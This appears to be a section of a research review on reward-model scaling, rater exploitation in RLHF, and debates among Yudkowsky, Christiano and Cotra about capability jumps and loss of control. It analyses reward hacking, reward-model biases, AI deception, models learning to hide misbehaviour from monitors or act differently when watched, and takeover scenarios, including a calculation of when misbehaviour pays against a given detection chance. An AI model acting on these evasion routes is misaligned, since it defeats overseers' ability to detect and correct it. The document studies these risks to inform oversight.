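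A judge's accuracy poorly predicted how well it worked as a reward. Judges that reasoned before judging were more accurate on human-written stories at every size, but the policies they trained had lower peaks in seven of eight matched settings. The two kinds of judge had also been trained by different methods, so reasoning may not be the cause. In another comparison, a reasoning judge with 79.2% accuracy trained a better policy than a later version of the same judge with 82.3%. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, Kim, Kang and colleagues likewise report that scores on reward-model benchmarks correlate only weakly with the quality of the resulting policies. A developer who switches to a larger, more accurate reward model could therefore get a worse policy.

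In one clear case of overoptimisation, a 4B policy's rating from its own 4B reasoning judge rose from 1,808 to 1,971 between steps 320 and 460, while its gold rating fell from 803 to 501. Policy size seemed to matter with the reasoning judges, unlike in Gao and colleagues' experiment. The 0.6B and 1.7B policies were still near their best at the end of training, but the 4B policy peaked at around step 320 and the 8B policy at around step 130. Raychev and colleagues suggest that larger policies may find a judge's weaknesses sooner. This pattern is the best evidence here for the capability-gap explanation, but it rests on single runs, and larger policies showed no such early decline under the non-reasoning judges.

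The gold model is the weakest part of the study. In one of the settings where the judge gave its verdict directly, 94% of the best policy's stories began with the same line. A model that compares two stories at a time cannot detect this repetition, but a person who read twenty of them would notice it. A different, much larger model compared the two kinds of policy and preferred those from the non-reasoning judges in 42 of 80 cases, which is no clear preference. Some of the improvement the 32B model measured may reflect only its own preferences.

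### Which judgements improve with scale

*WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a study by Alibaba's Qwen team and Fudan University, trained reward models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on about 15 million pairs of answers from the StackExchange question-and-answer forums. In each pair, the preferred answer was the one with more net votes. The study then tested the models on three kinds of judgement.

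| Kind of judgement | Example | Effect of scale |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | Reject a well-written answer that is off-topic or contains a planted error | All sizes improved steadily with more data |
| Objective | Prefer the correct solution to a mathematics or coding problem | The 72B model improved on every test, the 7B model on some, the 1.5B model on none |
| Subjective | Predict which answer users, annotators or GPT-4 preferred | No clear improvement with more data |

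The adversarial result supports the hope that larger reward models can solve the problem, since fluent answers with hidden errors are what rater exploitation produces. It also fits Zhou's finding that larger judges from one family were fooled somewhat less.

The subjective result probably has more than one cause. People disagree about things like how long an answer should be, so a larger model may have no single standard to approach. Wang and colleagues found that style explained part of the failure. After they corrected for length and formatting, the 72B model did better than the 7B model on the human judgements, although more training data still brought no improvement.

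Early in training, a model picked the voters' favourite 82% of the time when it was the longer answer, but 57% of the time when it was the shorter one. Accuracy on the shorter favourites rose slowly, while accuracy on the longer ones held steady. Throughout training, the models' choices depended on length more than the voters' own choices did. This excess is fitting error and shrank with more data and larger models, but the voters' own preference for length remains in the labels.

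### Biases that persist

Length bias has the same two sources in ordinary preference data. According to *Patterning in Practice* (2026), people choose the longer answer in 56–63% of pairs across open datasets, and reward models turn this mild imbalance into a strong link between length and reward. Part of this link is legitimate, because a longer answer often contains more information.

Developers have tried to remove length bias. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models, including one that led a major benchmark, on primary-school mathematics problems. It compared a wrong answer with a concise correct answer and with a wordy version of the same correct answer. An older model favoured the wordy version. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the data to discourage padding, had the opposite bias and sometimes preferred a concise wrong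 answer to a wordy correct one.

Confidence was a more consistent problem. All five reward models preferred a wrong answer stated directly to the same answer with an admission of doubt. Adding such an admission to the correct answer reduced their accuracy by an average of 22.6%. Training a policy against any of them would discourage it from admitting doubt, whether or not its answers were correct.

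Fein and colleagues reduced some of these biases with a simple method. For example, they compared a reward model's internal activity on hedged and direct answers, found the direction in which the two differed, and removed it. The method worked for length, expressions of doubt and the order of answers, without noticeably reducing overall accuracy. It did not work well for sycophancy, which seems to be hard to separate from the model's other judgements. The study shows that good reward models still have these biases, but the largest of the five models had only 8 billion parameters, so it does not show that much larger ones would have them too.

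Removing one bias can also shift optimization pressure to another. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites work by Beigi and colleagues in which a policy that learned to exploit either length or sycophancy also increased the other.

Larger models may even bring biases of their own. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) had reward models score every possible one-word answer to questions such as "What is the greatest thing ever?" Models built on Google's Gemma tended to favour words about relationships, such as "love", while those built on Meta's Llama gave more weight to words about achievement and independence, such as "freedom". The difference appeared even between models trained on identical preference data, so it can't have come from the raters.

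Christian and colleagues traced the difference to the underlying language models. When they compared the two families directly, the difference appeared in all 21 pairings and generally grew with model size. Preferring "love" or "freedom" is not a mistake, and they did not train reward models at every size. Still, the result gives reason to doubt that a larger reward model always reflects its raters more faithfully.

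### What raters would say on reflection

The best argument for larger reward models is that they might improve on the raters' judgements rather than just copy them. A large language model already has a great deal of knowledge about medicine, programming and human psychology. It might use that knowledge to infer what the raters were trying to reward from their hurried choices, and to predict what they would say with more time and information. Weak-to-strong generalisation relies on the same hope. *Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision* gives some support for it, since reward models improved on standard benchmarks after training on mathematical web text with no human judgements, evidently by drawing on knowledge that no rater supplied.

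The usual training objective penalises a reward model for judging answers better than its raters do. Suppose raters prefer a flattering falsehood to an honest correction 70% of the time, and loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's actual choice. A reward model that predicts the 70% exactly has an average loss of 0.61 on such pairs. One that gives the honest answer an 80% chance, as reflective raters might, has a loss of 1.19. With enough such pairs, training will push it towards the flattering answer, and a larger model is better able to learn exactly when raters prefer flattery. This is Yudkowsky's point about predictable errors, and it applies more strongly to better reward models.

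Like weak-to-strong generalisation, the reply works better if the errors look random. It also works better if developers change what they ask for, either by collecting fewer but better judgements, as Shlegeris suggests, or by telling a generative reward model to predict a careful expert's verdict. These measures are sensible, but much of the improvement then comes from better judgements or instructions rather than from the reward model's size.

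To test this reply, researchers could collect quick judgements on questions with known answers, hold out the questions most raters got wrong, and train reward models of several sizes on the rest. If accuracy on the held-out questions rose with model size, the larger models would be inferring something better than the raters' verdicts, whereas if it fell, they would be learning the raters' errors. The training data would still need to contain similar errors, or the test would be too easy.

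*WorldPM* comes fairly close, because its largest model learned from forum votes to recognise correct solutions to problems outside the forums. But the study did not isolate questions that the voters had got wrong. StackExchange voters also often know their subject, so learning to agree with them differs from learning to avoid the mistakes of a rater with three minutes to read a long article.

Passing that test would not be enough, because a judge's accuracy only weakly predicted the results of training against it. Researchers would also have to train a policy against the reward model and ask experts to spend days examining the outputs, because training will steer the policy towards cases where the reward model still shares the raters' habits. Where even careful experts lack the skill to judge the work, more time to reflect would not help them. A larger reward model might still be right about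 such work, but nobody could confirm it by comparing its scores with human judgements.

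## What a sudden jump would add

Better evaluation takes time to build, whether it relies on critics, debate or a larger reward model. The speed of progress therefore matters most for the last two premises of the critique, that developers fail to repair rater exploitation in time and that the result is catastrophic. A capability jump would leave developers too little time. But extra time helps only if failures appear while they are still harmless and the repairs work, and people disagree about both.

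### Problems that first appear in dangerous conditions

Yudkowsky expects many failures to appear too late. In his list for MIRI, he argues that developers must align an AI (make it pursue what they intend) on the "first critical try", the first time anyone runs a system that would kill everyone if it had the wrong goals. He gives his reasons in points 10 and 12 to 15.

Point 10 is that developers can't train an AI by letting it take lethal actions and penalising it afterwards. They have to train it in safe conditions, and its good behaviour has to carry over to dangerous ones. Point 12 is that a far more intelligent system has options that weaker systems lacked, so problems may first appear at that level, or return after an earlier patch had suppressed them.

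Point 13 gives the example of an AI that tries to deceive its developers by looking better aligned than it is. Yudkowsky guesses that about half of the alignment problems of superintelligence will first appear after AIs have started doing this. Developers could try to produce the later problems early, in a laboratory, but they would have to predict all the important ones and find solutions that keep working outside the laboratory.

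According to point 14, some problems may have no harmless version. An AI can't seriously consider killing and replacing its developers until it could succeed. Yudkowsky expects training against a toy imitation of that choice to produce patches that would almost certainly break in a superintelligence.

Only point 15 is about speed. Yudkowsky thinks fast capability gains are likely and may break many safeguards at once. He compares this to human evolution. For most of prehistory, people's desires led them to have plenty of descendants, but then new technology, including contraception, arrived far too fast for evolution to respond.

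The other four points need a threshold, which a model could reach after many years of steady improvement. Suppose an AI can't escape its developers' control until its ability reaches 100 on some scale. Whether models improve in steps of 1 or 20, developers won't have seen how a model at 100 behaves before they build one. With smaller steps, the last harmless model they studied was at 99 instead of 80. That helps a great deal if behaviour changes gradually, but very little otherwise.

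### Learning from earlier failures

Paul Christiano, who led the 2017 paper on RLHF, replied to Yudkowsky in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He accepts that the first critical try has to succeed, but argues that developers can learn from earlier failures. Researchers already have small examples of alignment failures they can use to test remedies. One is OpenAI's robot hand, which fooled people but did no harm and led to a fix.

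Christiano also doubts that developers face a drastic shift from safe to dangerous conditions. He argues that developers keep training as ability rises, so each model resembles the one before. By the time a model can build a devastating technology, other models will have done something slightly less impressive. Training also rewards impressive work, so it selects against models that might hide their ability and wait.

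His answer to point 13 is that researchers can study deception before it becomes dangerous. Deception alone would be fatal, so the later problems hardly matter unless researchers solve it, and once they do, they can study the rest. This seems right about the order of events, but it assumes that researchers can tell whether they have succeeded, and ordinary tests may not distinguish a model that has stopped deceiving people from one that has become better at it.

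MIRI's *The Problem* (2025) narrows the disagreement a little. It repeats that many problems don't appear at safe levels of ability, but it accepts that the first AIs to plot against their evaluators are bad at it. It warns that some observers conclude from these clumsy attempts that the behaviour is harmless. So MIRI also expects some early warning of deception, but partly doubts that people will take it seriously. Christiano treats the same evidence as important. According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, he could change his mind after seeing whether AIs become deceptive and how they respond to simple oversight.

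Gradual progress in Christiano's sense may still be fast. He expects AI to go from having a large impact to transforming the world within years, and possibly months. He also thinks companies can probably build valuable products without solving alignment, so commercial pressure won't force them to solve it. A long record of gradual progress also doesn't rule out a later jump. A comment on *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* describes gradual, predictable improvement up to AI that can do research on its own, followed by a jump to superintelligence unless someone interrupts it.

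### Losing control without a jump

Christiano doesn't think gradual progress is safe, either. In *What failure looks like* (2019), he describes how people could lose control over many years because some goals are easier to measure than others. It is easier to reduce reported crimes than to prevent crime, and easier to persuade people than to help them work out what is true. Trial and error works better for goals that are easy to measure, and machine learning makes it far more powerful.

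For example, law enforcement might use AI to reduce complaints and make people feel safer, and eventually do this by suppressing complaints and hiding its failures. For a while, people can fix such problems by improving the measures and banning particular abuses. But the systems grow too complex for people to repair by reasoning about them, so the repairs also come to depend on trial and error towards some measurable goal. There may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong.

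Rater approval is another easily measured goal, so this story extends the critique of RLHF to a whole society. In the story, people fail to fix things because they can no longer tell what needs fixing. Slower progress would only postpone this failure, unless people used the time to find better ways of judging results.

Christiano also describes a more abrupt ending. Some AI systems seek influence, which is useful for almost any goal, and behave well while they depend on people's trust. Then a shock such as a war or a cyberattack makes many automated systems fail together, and people can't recover. The collapse is sudden even though no model's ability has jumped. Fixing every small failure could make the collapse harder to foresee, because developers may never see a medium-sized failure that persuades people to act.

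Christiano thinks fast progress would make all this worse, but he is worried even if people have several years. He offers little evidence of how likely his scenarios are, but they make it hard to argue that catastrophe requires a jump.

### Whether penalties teach concealment

Slow progress gives developers more chances to patch a model, but Cotra argues that patching may teach it the wrong lesson. If the company in Cotra's story caught its model planning violence or bypassing security, it would probably penalise that behaviour heavily, along with any similar cases it could find. Cotra expects detectable misbehaviour to fall dramatically as a result. But the model would then get the most reward by avoiding whatever people could later punish. They couldn't punish a successful takeover, so the penalties would favour waiting until one could succeed.

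A simple calculation illustrates the incentive. Suppose undetected misbehaviour earns $g$ more than honesty, detected misbehaviour costs $L$, and the chance of detection is $q$. Misbehaviour pays when

$$(1-q)\,g > qL, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad q < \frac{g}{g+L}$$

If $g$ is 1 and $L$ is 9, the model gains on average from misbehaving whenever the chance of detection is below 10%. Raising $L$ to 99 lowers that threshold to 1%. If the model can predict with certainty that misbehaviour will go undetected, no penalty will deter it.

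Whether a penalty deters misbehaviour depends largely on how well the model can tell when people are watching. If every opportunity to misbehave looks the same to the model and people catch 5% of misbehaviour, a penalty of 99 deters all of it. If the model can recognise the 5% of cases people are watching, it behaves in those and misbehaves in the rest. Cotra accepts in the *Appendices* that developers could create useful doubt by staging fake opportunities and penalising the model for taking them. But a model that finds a security flaw using knowledge no human has can be fairly sure it isn't a test.

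Penalties can have a similar effect on a policy that doesn't plan. If raters notice one trick 90% of the time and another 10%, penalties will remove the obvious trick much faster. Williams and colleagues saw something like this in their booking simulation, where filtering out harmful conversations led the policy to replace lies with subtle discouragement. In point 27, Yudkowsky extends the worry to tools that read a model's thoughts, because training against such a detector partly improves the thoughts and partly makes bad ones harder to detect.

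Optimists reply that early lessons may last. Adults punish children for stealing when the children are too clumsy to get away with it, and most grow up unwilling to steal even when they could get away with it. Cotra doubts that models will be like this, because many other habits would also have earned reward early on, and an aversion to cheating would have to last while training constantly rewarded the model for dropping it. Early lessons would also shape a language model less than a child, since the model already has knowledge about reward. The point about constant rewards is weaker if developers have left few opportunities to cheat, since the aversion would then reduce the model's reward very little.

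Another reply is that training often generalises better than theory predicts. Cotra answers that a model generalises well, in this sense, when it keeps earning high reward in new situations. If fooling people earns high reward, a model that generalises well will keep fooling them.

Developers can also repair the evaluation instead of penalising the exploits they catch. Once OpenAI's white lines let raters see that the robot hand was hovering, hovering stopped earning approval, so the policy no longer had that exploit to conceal. Cotra's argument applies less to such repairs, though it still applies wherever raters have other blind spots. Cotra thinks it might help to tell evaluators to reward honest methods even when the results are less impressive.

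Detected misbehaviour could fall because training is removing it or because the model is learning to hide it, and Cotra expects the two sides could cite the same evidence for years. Developers could learn more by keeping one method of detection out of training. Suppose the monitor used in training and a separate audit each find misbehaviour in 10% of episodes, and after the penalties the monitor finds it in 1%. If the audit also finds about 1%, the penalties probably reduced the misbehaviour itself. If the audit still finds 8%, the model has mostly learned to avoid the monitor. The audit might share the monitor's blind spots, and it loses its value once developers train on its findings. But without some such check, slower progress could just mean more rounds of training the model to conceal misbehaviour.

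### Abrupt behaviour from gradual gains

Christiano's argument works best if failures get worse gradually. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested whether they do in four simulations: traffic control, a pandemic, insulin dosing and the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine flawed rewards and trained policies of different sizes on each, the largest with 100 to 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest. For five of the rewards, larger policies scored lower on the true reward, and in four of those cases the decline was sudden.

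In one simulation, cars joined a highway from a ramp, and the policy drove some of them. The researchers wanted short journeys but rewarded high average speed. Smaller policies learned to merge, which slowed the other traffic slightly, but larger policies stopped their cars on the ramp. This raised the average speed because highway traffic no longer had to slow down, but the cars on the ramp were stuck, so the average journey became much longer.

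Gradual gains in ability can cause a switch like this. Suppose, using invented numbers, that doing the task properly earns 10 points at any level of ability, while an exploit earns 2 points per unit of ability. At an ability of 4, the exploit would earn only 8, so the policy does the task. At an ability of 6, the exploit earns 12 and the policy switches to it. The reward rises only from 10 to 12, but true quality collapses. A developer who watched only the policy's behaviour would have no warning of the switch.

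In this example, though, the exploit's value was rising all along. A developer who deliberately trained a policy with an ability of 4 to use the exploit would have seen how close it was to becoming worthwhile. Yudkowsky considers this kind of early laboratory work and points out its weakness, which is that the developer has to know what to look for.

Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies without measuring the true reward, by comparing each policy's actions with those of a smaller, trusted policy. The best score was about 89%, where 50% is chance, but every detector scored below 60% on at least one task. The flawed rewards were hard to recognise in advance because most had a clear positive correlation with the true reward.

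Larger policies did not always fail abruptly. In the insulin simulation, they reduced patients' health risk but gradually raised the cost of treatment, which was the true standard. In Riverraid, where the plane was rewarded for surviving without shooting, larger policies also did better at the real game. The study used small networks and programmed rewards, so there were no raters to fool. A sudden failure may also be easier to notice afterwards than a slow one, since anyone who measured journey times would have spotted the blocked ramp immediately.

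The results are therefore better evidence against forecasting failures from trends than against noticing them once they happen. This matters most where a single failure would be irreversible. Just below a threshold like the one in the traffic simulation, a small increase in capability could be enough to cause serious harm, so ordinary progress could cause harm that would otherwise take a jump.

### A toy model of assisted evaluation

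Christiano doubts that people could build a reward that is safe for an arbitrarily capable AI to maximise. He is most hopeful about a reward that "gets smarter in parallel with the agent being trained". A toy model can show that this hope depends heavily on the size of each step in the agent's ability.

Suppose human raters on their own can judge work up to level 0, and each generation of AI is more able than the last by $s$. People judge each new generation with help from the previous one. With that help, they can judge anything the previous generation could do, plus a margin of $\delta$, because checking is often easier than producing. Generation $n$ has ability $ns$, so the assisted gap is

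$$ns - \big[(n-1)s + \delta\big] = s - \delta$$

The number of generations cancels out. If $s$ is 1 and $\delta$ is 0.5, the assisted gap stays at 0.5 for as long as this continues, while people without help fall another full unit behind each time. A developer could also reach level 4 in a single step:

| Route to level 4 | Gap without help | Gap with help |
|---|---|---|
| Four steps of 1 | 4 | 0.5 |
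| One step of 4 | 4 | 3.5 |

Raters without help end up four units behind with or without a jump, so a jump adds little to the critique of unassisted RLHF beyond making it apply sooner. It does much more to weaken the reply that AI can help the raters, because it makes the assisted gap seven times as large. Steps of 0.5 would close that gap.

In the model, the size of each step matters, not how long it takes. If progress doubles in speed and developers train helpers twice as often, the gap stays the same. Faster progress does harm when it leads developers to skip a step or rely on a helper before checking it.

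The model assumes that helpers are honest and that no generation inherits errors from the one before. Both assumptions are optimistic, since the critics in debate experiments quibbled and bluffed. Christiano makes a similar point in *What failure looks like*, arguing that anyone who wants to suppress influence-seeking AI must understand more than it does, and that any AI used to suppress it faces the same pressure to seek influence.

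Smaller steps also mean more handovers. Suppose an honest helper has a 95% chance of producing an honest successor, and a dishonest one always produces a dishonest successor. The whole chain stays honest 81% of the time over four steps and 66% over eight. A single large step involves only one handover, though the wider gap would make the chance of failure much higher than 5%. Developers can improve these odds by finding and replacing dishonest helpers, which is easier when progress is slow.

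Inherited errors accumulate in a similar way. If each generation adds new errors in 1% of its work and passes on half of those it inherited, the error rate settles at about 2%. If it passes on all of them, the error rate reaches 20% after 20 generations.

The model also assumes that people can use all of the helper's ability. If they can use only 90% of it, the assisted gap reaches 1.4 by the tenth generation and keeps growing, even with smooth progress.

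### How large the steps are

Kinniment and colleagues estimate that task length doubles every 3.6 months. At that rate, a developer that releases a new model every six months would take steps in capability of roughly 1.7 doublings, and one that waits a year would take steps of roughly 3.3.

Individual steps are much harder to measure. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) compares two Anthropic models released two and a half months apart. Claude Opus 4.5 completed about half of the software tasks that take a person five hours. The equivalent estimate for Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, about 1.3 doublings more. But the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, or 0.1 to 3.7 doublings above five hours, so the data were compatible with both hardly any progress and a large jump.

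The doubling time is more reliable, but it may also be biased. ErnestScribbler points out that the people timed on the harder tasks may have been more skilled. That could change the estimated trend, and METR hasn't published the data needed to check.

A jump could come from AI speeding up AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined this using confidential information from the company. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR found a possible doubling of the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. Outsiders can't easily check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations.

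A doubling doesn't imply that progress will keep accelerating. The assessment made Davidson (2026, *Updates from METR report*) much more confident that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderately more confident that progress will then accelerate until it produces superintelligence. One reason is that a shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow progress.

Christiano is optimistic partly because he expects AI to greatly speed up alignment research by the time it can double the pace of AI research. If METR's estimate is right, AI may already have reached that point. Repairs will keep up only if work on evaluation has sped up about as much as work on capabilities.

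None of these figures measures the capability gap, which also depends on how well raters can check the work. A computer may need only minutes to verify a proof that would take a mathematician months to find, but it may take years to show that policy advice written in an hour was wrong.

METR's November update included some tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and that its staff found none of the designs useful. The staff could evidently recognise poor work, so this task is no evidence that models have overtaken their raters. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This result is less encouraging for AI-assisted evaluation, because a model that helps raters has to judge arguments, and raters need its help most on questions that no program can check.
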